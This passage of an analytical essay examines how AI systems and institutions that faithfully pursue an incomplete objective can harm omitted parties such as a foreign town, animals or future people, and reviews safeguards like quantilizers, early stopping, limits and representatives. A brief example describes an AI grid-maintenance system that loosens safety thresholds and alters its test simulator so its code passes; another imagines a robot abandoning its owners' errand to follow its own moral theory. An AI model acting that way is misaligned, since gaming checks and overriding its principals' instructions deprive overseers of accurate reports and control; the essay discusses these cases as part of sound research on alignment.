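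Midas made a specification error, a fault in the stated objective and not in how anyone pursued it. The water authority made one too, if it meant to be fair to the town. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof also supports the objection. It applies whether the objective leaves out the designer's own forgotten wishes or other people's welfare, so it is hard to say that the two omissions have different causes.

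The cases still differ in who suffers. Midas discovered his mistake at the next meal and had every reason to ask for the wish to be undone. If his touch had turned only a neighbouring kingdom's food to gold, he would have eaten well, grown rich and recommended the wish to others. The wish would have been just as badly worded, but he would not have discovered the fault from his own meals.

Wiener's test also depends on who "we" are. If the authority has never cared about the town, the purpose put into the machine is the one the authority really desires, and the system passes. The King Midas problem covers omissions that the designer would regret, but it does not obviously cover a designer who learns about the town's wells and does not care.

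### A matter for politics

The opposite objection is that leaving someone out of a measure is a moral or political dispute, and engineers should not call it a safety failure. Kevin Baum argues for separating safety from ethics because, if safety also required good goals, every judgement of safety would depend on a moral theory. He proposes that an AI system is safe if it does no harm beyond what its intended purpose requires, so it can be safe even if its purpose is terrible. His example is CritIs, an imaginary system that terrorists use to attack power and water supplies. He counts it as safe because it never malfunctions, though plainly unethical.

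A related argument starts from how many people use the word "alignment", to mean getting AI systems to do what people want. People spend most of their money on themselves and their families, and many dislike animal suffering but eat meat anyway. A system that served them perfectly would probably give them more of what they already buy, leaving farmed chickens no better off. One can call that a moral failure, but the engineers would have succeeded in building a system that does what people want.

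The problem with the argument about safety is that engineers already protect people who never agreed to use a product. For example, they test what the front of a car does to a pedestrian. Deciding that pedestrians count was a moral decision, but protecting them is still part of car safety. Kevin Baum himself includes rights violations and discrimination among the harms that matter, and he quotes a well-known definition of AI accidents that covers unintended harm from "incorrect objective functions".

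Whether the objection holds depends on whether the harm was unintended. If the authority wanted to protect the town and forgot to say so, the dry wells are an accident in the ordinary sense. If it knew about the town and decided that foreigners did not matter, the dry wells are not an accident, and the town's grievance is political. The objection is therefore right about deliberate omissions and wrong about careless ones. Many real omissions fall in between because nobody made a decision, as when a designer lets a self-driving car learn only from its passengers. In those cases, an investigator can again ask whether the people who set the objective would object to its effects.

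This objection, that the problem is not for safety researchers to study, fits badly with the King Midas objection that they already study it. If the narrow definition of safety is correct, researchers could solve every safety problem and the town's wells would still run dry, which is close to what people mean when they call the problem separate.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call the focus on safety "necessary but incomplete" in *Positive Alignment*. They want AI to support human and ecological flourishing as well. They also drew on companies' frameworks and draft regulations to list eleven categories of harm, including weapons, cyberattacks, privacy and election interference. None of the categories or examples mentions animals or future people, although one entry, "unintended side effects", could cover harm to either.

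Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings* argues that excluding animals from the definition of harm is a moral choice, not a technical one, and that this choice also determines which harms people will fail to see. Animal Ethics campaigns for animals, so it is not neutral about who should count. But its point about what people fail to see holds whether or not animals should count, because a company has little reason to measure something it doesn't classify as harm.

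LaCroix replies instead that disputes over authority don't fit the common split of alignment into a technical question (how to put values into a machine) and a moral one (which values to put in). The water authority's engineers and the townspeople might agree completely about the ethics of sharing water and still disagree about who gets to write the objective.

### Correcting an obedient system

The strongest practical objection is that an obedient system can be corrected. Once the engineers learn about the wells, they can add the town to the objective, and the system will promptly start protecting it. A system with a hidden goal might resist the change. Anyone choosing between the two would want the faithful one, and OpenAI now asks for something similar. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a new section of the company's principles instructs models to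 support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report disagreements and signs that something has gone wrong.

How much this helps depends on how soon someone notices. If a system does $h$ units of harm a day, overseers review it every $T$ days, and each review has a chance $p$ of revealing the harm, the expected harm before correction is

$$H=\frac{hT}{p}$$

because discovery takes $1/p$ reviews on average. Let the pumping dry up two wells a day, and let the authority hold a review every 30 days. If a review always reveals the problem, the town loses 60 wells. If the chance is one in ten, it loses 600 on average, supposing it has that many. As $p$ approaches zero, the expected loss grows without limit, even though the off switch works perfectly.

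The formula is too optimistic in one respect, because it treats the reviews as independent. If the reviewers miss the wells the first time because none of them thinks the town matters, they will probably miss them the second time for the same reason. Suppose the authority is equally likely to look at the town every month or never to look at it. The average $p$ is one half, which suggests a loss of 120 wells. But the loss is 60 wells if the authority looks every month, and if it never looks, the pumping continues until the ten years are up or the wells are gone.

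Overseers who overlook the same people the measure leaves out have the power to correct the system but see nothing to correct. Even overseers with good information may make little use of that power, like the doctors who corrected the hospital algorithm's scores only slightly.

Irreversible harm is a further problem, because a correction stops future damage but can't undo past damage. If a system does permanent damage before its first review, its obedience makes the outcome no better for its victims. The authority, for example, could pipe water to the town within a year but could not restore the compacted clay.

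*What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* takes this worry much further, arguing that AI systems will eventually make most decisions about farming and wild nature because humans in the loop would only make those decisions worse. Shaping the systems' values before that handover might then be the last chance to influence how future animals fare. This depends on the handover happening and on nobody being able to reverse it. If people stay in charge, how animals fare will still depend on what those people care about.

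A system that refused correction for the sake of omitted parties could easily be worse than an obedient one. Kevin Baum imagines a world where philosophers have found the true moral theory and engineers have built it into every robot. The Jones family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, and it never comes back because it has gone to dig wells and weave mosquito nets for the world's poorest people. That robot is acting on a correct theory. A robot that relied on a mistaken welfare weight for chickens and ignored anyone who tried to change it could do enormous damage to people or to chickens. Obedience is therefore worth having, but it protects an omitted party only if somebody gives the right order in time.

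### Animals in alignment research

Animals offer the best evidence on whether any of this applies to real AI systems, because we know that they exist and can be harmed. *Including animals in ethics applied to AI* (Singer and Tse, 2023) found that only one of 72 statements of AI ethics principles mentioned animals, and it came from the Serbian government. Of more than 200 papers and books on AI ethics, seven mentioned them. Conscious machines, which were still hypothetical, received far more discussion.

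Tse, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Alignment* that an AI system could be aligned in the usual sense and still put animals at serious risk. Alignment proposals try to make systems safe and beneficial for humans by having them follow human intentions, preferences or values. These proposals largely disregard animals, which are most of the beings whose welfare matters. The argument rests on the modest moral premise that people should prevent harm to animals when doing so requires little sacrifice.

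The premise is modest enough to accept without settling how a chicken's capacity for welfare compares with a person's. It also rules out a good deal, including trades like the last one in Neth's example of two people, where the resident gains very little from what the foreigner loses. But it would do little for hens in crowded barns if giving them more space costs a lot. Someone could reply that human values already include some concern for animals, but that would count animals' welfare only indirectly.

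AI training can also affect animals by accident. Companies train chatbots not to claim that they are conscious, partly because such claims can feed users' delusions. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) found that safety training also changed how three small open models rated the minds of others. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models gave animals an average of 4.04, while 500 people gave them an average of 6.25. The researchers estimate that the models' average would have been 5.59 without the effect of the safety training. The training did not significantly change how the models rated human minds.

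This resembles faithful execution of an incomplete objective on a small scale. The developers wanted fewer claims of machine consciousness, and the training reduced them, but it also shifted the models' view of animals, though no one had asked for that. The study does not show that the models treat animals worse, because rating how much mind an animal has is different from making a decision about a farm. The average person's rating also need not be correct.

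### Teaching a model to consider animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to change whose welfare a model considers. Midtraining is an extra stage between a language model's first training on a mass of text and its later training as an assistant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh midtrained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on several thousand documents that another AI model wrote in the style of institutional reports. The documents presented concern for animals as a normal part of good decisions and as something that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop, but never told the reader to care about animals.

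For comparison, the researchers trained a copy of the model on questions with compassionate answers. They then gave both copies a test called ANIMA, or Animal Norms In Moral Assessment. Its 26 questions cover topics such as farming, city planning and unfamiliar species. An AI judge marks each answer pass or fail on up to 13 criteria, including whether the model mentions large-scale harm to animals when the question does not, and whether it avoids extending concern to things that could not plausibly have feelings. A model that refuses to discuss the subject cannot score well.

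Companies continue to train their models after this stage, so Brazilek and Tidmarsh also trained both copies on ordinary examples unrelated to animals.

| Ordinary examples added | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The documents had a large effect at first, but most of their lead disappeared after further training on 2,500 ordinary examples. The remaining 6.2-point gap was statistically significant, but the half-point gap after 5,000 examples was not. Brazilek and Tidmarsh list gains that survive later training among their contributions, which is true only for the smaller amount of training. Companies use far more than 5,000 examples, though they could also use far more documents.

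In the last row, the gap closed because the score of the copy trained on questions and answers rose by ten points, even though the added examples were not about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the format of the two sets of examples explains this. The table doesn't include a copy trained without material about animals, so it cannot show whether either kind of training left a lasting benefit.

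In another experiment, with a more hopeful result, a model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards humans than one trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained significant after ordinary training. Other researchers have found that the effects of midtraining last, perhaps because they started with a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

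Several weaknesses make the exact scores unreliable. The copy trained on documents received about 27 times as much relevant text as the other copy. Nobody has checked the AI judge against human experts. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also wrote the documents. When the researchers tried documents from three models, Gemini's led to the highest scores, which may be because they were better or because the judge scores its own style more highly. ANIMA also measures what a model writes about animals, which may differ from what it would do if it ran a farm.

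Training on the animal documents greatly changed whom the model took into account, as measured by the animal test, but did not significantly change its scores on standard safety tests of power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, and resistance to harmful requests. The researchers treat this second result as reassuring, but it is also the most relevant evidence on whether this is a separate safety problem. A company that relied on the safety tests could teach its model to consider animals, lose most of the effect in later training, and see nothing unusual in its results. The finding comes from one small model, and the lack of a significant change does not prove that there was none. But it is what one would expect if tests of obedience reveal little about whose welfare a model counts.

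### Whom the companies tell their models to consider

The goals in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published principles for its models, included preventing serious harm "to users or others". *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the principles around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

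Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes faithfulness to human intent as the spec's foundation. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected". On a natural reading, "those affected" includes the town across the border. It could also include hens and people not yet born, but a model that attributes little mind to animals might not read it that way.

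The principles therefore give parties outside the objective some protection, but they give users most of the control. Mowshowitz points out that the instruction to control and communicate side effects has moved from the highest level, which users cannot override, to one they can. He reports an AI model's opinion that this makes no practical difference, because of what users could already do. But the change matters for parties outside the objective, because nearly all harm to them is a side effect, and users have the least reason to worry about it.

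OpenAI does not let its models add people to the objective themselves. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company warns that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" would replace human judgement with its own. The model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked, but the user decides what to do. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, likewise describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal and not one for models to pursue on their own. This is a sensible precaution against models that abandon their assigned tasks, but it leaves omitted parties dependent on the people giving the instructions, who may be the ones who left them out.

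Mowshowitz also compares OpenAI's old and new lists of risks. The old list had misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new one has manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. The faithful water system fits only the last category, and imperfectly, since nobody at the authority meant any harm.

Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the latest update has widened the difference. The two approaches can go wrong in different ways. A rule protects whoever its words cover, so a reader can look for gaps. A model with a considerate character might extend that consideration to beings that no rule mentions, but how far depends on what it learned in training, and the results with Llama suggest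 that such learning can fade.

Neither kind of document guarantees how a model will behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new principles. Someone who wants to know whose welfare a model considers has to test the model as well as read the document.

### Cause, detection or remedy

Harm from faithfully executing a flawed measure has no separate cause of its own. If the designer meant the measure to count the party it omits, the cause is a specification error, as it was for Midas. If the designer did not, the cause is a decision about whose interests matter, and governments made such decisions long before they had computers. AI can make the consequences larger and faster, but that is true of most AI failures.

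The strongest reason to treat faithful execution of a flawed measure as a separate safety problem is that the harm is harder to detect. Midas discovers his mistake because he is hungry, and a lying system's reports don't match the facts. A faithful system that harms an omitted party gives neither sign. Its reports are true, its overseers are satisfied, and those it harms may be unable to complain. To find the harm, someone has to think of the omitted party and then measure how it is doing. The ANIMA study gives this some experimental support, but one study of a small model is limited evidence.

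The claim about remedy is partly right. Changing the objective works the same way whether the measure omits the king's dinner or a foreign town's water, and an obedient system makes the change easy. But the people in charge must want to change it. Midas, who was harmed himself, needed no persuading. The water authority may have to raise its voters' bills to protect a town that has no vote, and it would still face that decision if the system were more honest or obedient.

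## Safeguards for those a measure leaves out

The water authority could fail the town across the border by never learning about the dry wells, or by learning about them and pumping anyway. Safeguards differ in which of these failures they mainly help prevent.

### Showing where the decision flips

The cheapest safeguard is to publish the result under several choices of who counts. Suppose a policy is worth $100 million to people and harms 50 million birds. An analyst who has no idea what a bird's welfare is worth can still calculate the value at which the policy fails:

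$$v^*=\frac{100\text{ million dollars}}{50\text{ million birds}}=2\text{ dollars per bird}$$

The policy does more harm than good if avoiding the harm to one bird is worth more than $2. Leitzel and Shaikh's easy first step for animals was this kind of calculation. Officials only have to decide whether the value is above or below $2, so one who values it at 10 cents and another who values it at a dollar can agree to go ahead.

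Counting another group moves the threshold. Suppose the policy will also cost people $300 million in 100 years.

| People who count | Net gain to people | The policy fails if a bird is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Those alive now | $100.0 million | $2.00 |
| Future people too, discounted at 7% | $99.7 million | $1.99 |
| Future people too, discounted at 3% | $84.4 million | $1.69 |
| Future people too, discounted at 2% | $58.6 million | $1.17 |

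Officials who value the harm at less than $1.17 or more than $2 a bird don't need to settle the discount rate, because it won't change their conclusion.

An official who relies on a single threshold can miss a better option, though. Ignoring the future loss again, suppose that changing the policy would cost $30 million and spare 40 million of the birds, which is 75 cents a bird. The changed policy is then better than the original if a bird is worth more than 75 cents. An official who values a bird at a dollar and looks only at the $2 threshold would wrongly approve the original.

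Thresholds also let people compare decisions. A ministry that approves a project with a threshold of 50 cents is treating a bird as worth at most 50 cents. If it rejects another project with a threshold of $3 to protect the same kind of bird, it is treating one as worth at least $3. These values are inconsistent, so the ministry can't justify both decisions by what it thinks the birds are worth.

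This assumes that the analyst thought of the birds and has a rough count. If estimates of their number range from 20 million to 100 million, the threshold could be anywhere from $5 to $1. And an official who doesn't care about birds can read the figure and approve the policy anyway.

### Thirty-one numbers instead of one

A government can also stop relying on a single total, as the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP recommended in May 2026 in *Counting What Counts*. Of the report's 31 indicators, five concern peace, human rights and respect for the planet, 14 describe how people live now, from disposable income to loneliness, and six cover poverty and inequality. The last six, included for the sake of future people, track produced, human, social, institutional and natural capital.

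Some of those six are rough. The indicator for institutional capital is the share of people who say they have confidence in the civil service, but people can have confidence in a civil service that works badly. For human capital, the group uses years of life lost to early death and the share of young people who are not in work, education or training.

The group acknowledges that the planet has intrinsic value. It also warns of a "sustainability mirage", in which growth in other kinds of capital hides ecological damage. But none of the 31 indicators measures the welfare of individual animals. The closest is an index of biodiversity intactness, which estimates how much of an area's original wildlife remains, so a country could move ten million hens from barns into cages without changing the index.

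The indicators also mostly leave out foreigners. They mainly describe what happens inside each country, so the town with the dry wells would show up in its own country's figures but not in those of the country that drained them. The group says that failing to measure such effects is "no longer tenable" and recommends developing indicators for them.

With several indicators, a gain in income can't hide a fall in life expectancy, as it could in a single total. But the group concedes that when one indicator improves and another gets worse, the set can't show whether a country is better off overall. Officials then have to weigh the indicators in their heads, where nobody can check the weights. An index would make the weights public, but it would let gains cancel losses again. The group considered household income adjusted for inequality, and a broader version that would also lower the score for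 poor health or a poor environment, but its members could not agree on any headline number.

Governments haven't agreed on one either. According to the United Nations' log (2026), Spain and Guyana opened talks on 7 May. Member states questioned the experts in June. In July, Spain asked for written contributions, and more than 160 arrived. The resulting paper of 4 September records that some contributors wanted no headline number, others a few, and others a single index. The talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia, with a roadmap towards a General Assembly resolution.

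United Nations University argues that a headline index is critically important because existing, scattered indicators often fail to guide decisions. Some countries are going ahead without one. At a July side event described by IISD (2026), a sustainable development institute, Mexico's representative said the country had linked existing data to 21 of the 31 indicators, and Britain's said it reports on 59 related indicators. More indicators leave fewer gaps, but Neth points out that even a whole set of proxies can miss what nobody can measure.

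### Optimising less

Another approach keeps the measure but pursues it less hard. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, summarises MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor's proposal for a system called a quantilizer. The designer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions people might take, weighted by likelihood. The system ranks these actions by the measure, keeps, say, the top 10 percent, and picks one of those at random.

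The random choice limits the expected harm. If an action has probability $\gamma(a)$ in the base distribution, a system that keeps the top share $q$ picks it with probability at most $\gamma(a)/q$. So if $c(a)$ is the harm an action does, and is never negative,

$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,E_{\gamma}[c]$$

Suppose one ordinary water plan in 10,000 would ruin a foreign town, doing 1,000 units of harm, and the rest are harmless. Picking an ordinary plan at random does 0.1 units of harm on average. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top-scoring 10 percent does at most 1 unit on average. A maximiser does 1,000 units if the ruinous plan scores highest.

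This bound holds for harms that nobody has listed or measured, so quantilizers, unlike most safeguards, give some protection to parties the designer never thought of. MIRI adds that quantilizers may avoid a problem with systems told to settle for a good enough score, which might build a maximiser to reach it. A quantilizer is unlikely to do so if people ordinarily wouldn't.

How much this protects anyone depends on how harmful ordinary behaviour already is. Suppose a fifth of ordinary egg farms use cages, and these are also the cheapest fifth. A quantilizer that keeps the cheapest 10 percent will choose cages every time. This raises the chance of a cage fivefold, well within the guaranteed factor of ten. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Even if the choices don't interact, the harm adds up. After 10,000 water plans, the bound allows 10,000 units of expected harm,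 equivalent to ten ruined towns.

Cross and colleagues still recommend designs of this kind over relying only on tests before release, partly because they might be easier to redirect once a mistake is discovered. But a quantilizer will seldom pick a brilliant plan that people would almost never think of.

AI companies already use a related method. As Marklund and colleagues describe, developers often penalise a language model for moving away from how it behaved before the last stage of training. In their version, the system chooses a distribution over policies $P$ that maximises

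$$\lambda\,E_P[\text{score}]-D(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

where $D$ measures how far $P$ has moved from the base distribution $P_0$, and a larger $\lambda$ means more optimisation. Goldilocks' Law, their result about weak optimisers, doesn't tell a designer how large $\lambda$ should be.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a case with five possible outputs, small enough to calculate everything exactly. The true reward starts at 0.31. Pursuing one proxy harder raises the true reward to about 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40, so an overseer who stopped at the peak would more than double it. With another proxy, the true reward falls from the start, so it is best not to pursue that proxy at all.

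Stopping at the right moment is called early stopping. Neth describes a relaxed version for governments and AI systems, in which they pursue the best available measure, stop when things start getting worse, look for a better measure, and repeat. This requires knowing only whether things are improving, not exactly how good they are.

Neth objects that even this is hard to know. The effects may arrive late, and something else may have caused them. If wells dry up during a drought, engineers have to work out how much of the damage their pumping did.

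The method can fail simply because the figures arrive late. Suppose Neth's resident and foreigner have a total welfare of 6.58, with the foreigner at 3, and an optimiser takes half a unit from the foreigner every month. Overseers with immediate figures would see the total fall to 6.34 after a month and stop the optimiser. If the figures took another four months to arrive, the total would be down to 4.72 by the time the overseers saw the first fall. The UN expert group says that several of its indicators currently arrive two to four years late.

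And overseers who look only at the counted group, as the water authority's might, would never see a reason to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed changing the measure before it does damage. At each point, the measure would cover the features where resources make the most and the least difference to true value, while the other features stayed constant. They proved that this can lead to the best possible state. Neth replied that the designer would have to measure every feature and its effect on true value, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

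### Limits that no total can override

A welfare weight makes harm to somebody count against an action, but a big enough gain can still outweigh that harm. A limit rules out the harm regardless of the gain. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits side constraints, meaning that a person's rights restrict what others may do in pursuit of their goals, however worthy. Minimum standards for food, water or space work in a similar way.

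Even a crude limit on an optimiser can greatly improve the outcome. In Neth's example, optimising for the resident alone leaves the foreigner at 0 and the total at 4.25. If the law guarantees the foreigner 2, the total is 6, and if it guarantees 3, the total is 6.58, almost the best possible. This works even if the optimiser's objective leaves the foreigner out, and it doesn't require agreement on exactly how much he should count.

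Someone whom a measure leaves out, and whom only a limit protects, gets the minimum and nothing more. A farmer who maximises profit and has to give each hen a certain amount of space will give her exactly that much. The limit also covers only what it specifies, so the farmer can still save on straw or keep twice as many hens.

Limits can conflict with one another. With the resources in Neth's example, the law could guarantee 4 to either person, but not to both. A lawmaker then has to decide whose guarantee takes priority, which requires the weighing that limits were supposed to avoid.

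Risk causes a similar difficulty. Somebody will eventually die on almost every road, so a ban on any chance of death would stop all building. If officials instead allow a yearly risk of death of one in a million per person, a project that exposes 50 million people to that risk can be expected to kill 50 of them a year. Whether that is acceptable probably depends on what the project is for.

The UN expert group says that violations such as torture and forced disappearances cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics, and it wants legal and institutional safeguards alongside the numbers. It also endorses planetary boundaries, the environmental limits within which people can live safely. But its two indicators for respect for the planet, greenhouse gas emissions and biodiversity intactness, show only the direction of change, and neither sets a level that a country must not cross.

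For AI systems, Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives based on outcomes from objectives based on the actions themselves, such as how closely they match what people do. A rule against pumping below a certain depth restricts an action, so it applies however cheap the water would be. The drawback of basing objectives on actions is that much of the hope for very capable AI rests on rewarding results that people don't know how to achieve, such as a cure for cancer.

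Adding rules one at a time may also never prevent every harm. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI system that maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts something down, so the system loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An engineer could forbid both, but there are too many other ways to go wrong to list in advance.

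### Somebody to speak for them

People who can't object may do better if somebody has the job of objecting for them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Under the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, the Commissioner can review a public body, require it to hand over information unless another law forbids that, and make recommendations. A review looks at whether the body takes account of the long-term impact of its actions, according to *Sections 20 to 22*, the official notes on these powers. The Commissioner has no veto, but the body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or decides on an alternative.

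The first Commissioner, Sophie Howe, used the power in 2022 to examine how the Welsh Government itself was carrying out the Act. Her best-known fight was against a new stretch of the M4 motorway near Newport. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road in 2019, but he cited its cost and the damage it would do to wetlands, so it is hard to say how much difference she made.

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) partly credits the Act for ambitious transport policies. In a later account of a year's work, the Commissioner reports 492 instances of expert advice and says that more than half of the report's recommendations have already been accepted or adopted. These are the office's own figures about its success, and accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out. Welsh Government (2026) responds to the 46 recommendations addressed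 to it, the first of which asks it to commit to reviewing how the Act has worked. Senedd Research's *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* notes that more public bodies are due to come under the Act.

Some of the recommendations mainly help living people. One asks every public sector organisation to commit by 2027 to a plan for becoming accredited as a Real Living Wage employer. Another asks for plans to close gaps in health. Both may also benefit later generations. But those generations can't complain, so their representative might easily drift towards favouring the living people they work with every day.

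The UK's Animal Sentience Committee has a narrower job. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 lets it report on whether the government is paying "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm animals' welfare. A minister must then respond to Parliament within three months. The Act covers vertebrates, along with octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The government added these invertebrates in 2021, before the Committee existed, after a scientific review found strong evidence that they are sentient.

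The Committee can't block a policy. It also assesses how ministers decide, so a minister who carefully considers what a policy will do to hens and then approves it anyway has passed the Committee's test. The law requires ministers to give Parliament an explanation, but they still decide whether to change the policy.

Both bodies also have to speak for constituents whose interests conflict. A dam that will last 100 years may be good for people in 2080 and bad for people in 2180, who will have to take it down. Protecting foxes is bad for hens. A representative has to choose between these interests without a vote or survey of the constituents.

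### Acting without knowing who counts

The official who decides may be honestly unsure whether birds count. Acting on whichever view seems most likely would ignore them completely at 49 percent confidence that they matter. Several philosophers instead recommend spreading credence, or degree of belief, over the views and choosing the option with the highest expected value:

$$EV(a)=\sum_i p_i\,V_i(a)$$

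Here $p_i$ is the credence in view $i$, and $V_i(a)$ is how good that view takes option $a$ to be.

Suppose an official is 80 percent confident that birds matter only for their value to people, and 20 percent confident that the harm to each bird is as bad as losing $10. The official can adopt the original policy, which harms 50 million birds, adopt the changed version, which harms 10 million, or do nothing. The last column shows the same values on another scale, explained below.

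| Option | Birds don't count | Each bird counts for $10 | Expected value | Expected value, equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original policy | +$100 million | −$400 million | 0 | 1.47 |
| Changed policy | +$70 million | −$30 million | +$50 million | 1.30 |

The changed policy has the highest expected value in dollars, although it is not the best option under either view. The method is attractive because it finds compromises that lose a little value under the likelier view and avoid a large loss under the other.

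The difficulty is that the calculation needs a common scale. The two views here agree about what a dollar does for people, which seems a natural basis for comparing them, but on that scale a view that counts more beings usually has more at stake. Someone with 1 percent credence in a view on which each bird counts for $1,000 would have to reject the original policy, because the expected loss to birds would be $500 million. A view can therefore dominate the decision, even at low credence, if the values it assigns are large enough. Other pairs of views share no unit, such as one that ranks outcomes by total welfare and one that forbids breaking promises.

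William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord suggest rescaling views that can't otherwise be compared so that each one's scores have the same variance across the options. The last column applies this method, dividing each view's scores by their standard deviation before averaging. The original policy now ranks first, though the credences and facts haven't changed. The method stops a view from dominating just because its scores are more spread out, but it makes the result depend on which options are on the list, and it can erase a real difference in how much is at stake under each view.

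Nick Bostrom has proposed imagining a parliament instead, in which each view gets delegates in proportion to its credence and the delegates bargain. Delegates for the view that birds count might give up a vote on roads in return for the changed policy. The final vote then needs no common scale, though somebody still has to work out what deals the delegates would make.

None of these methods helps a party that every view under consideration leaves out. They are also easy to manipulate, since an official who wants the original policy can justify it by claiming only 5 percent credence in the view that counts birds' welfare.

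### Matching the safeguard to the failure

The safeguards work best together. For instance, an early stop needs an indicator to trigger it, and a representative can ask for the flip value that an analyst left out.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Who can still lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Flip values | Analysts omit a party because they can't put a price on its welfare | Parties nobody thought of |
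| Several indicators | A gain in one total hides a loss | Parties without an indicator |
| Quantilizers | A search finds an extreme plan that harms somebody | Parties that ordinary plans already harm |
| Early stopping | A measure helps for a while and then starts doing damage | Parties whose losses overseers notice late or never |
| Rights and minimum standards | Large gains to some outweigh severe harm to others | Parties harmed in ways the rule doesn't name |
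| Representatives | Nobody with access to the decision speaks for a party | Parties whose representative ministers can overrule |
| Spreading credence | Officials act as if they were certain who counts | Parties that none of the views counts |
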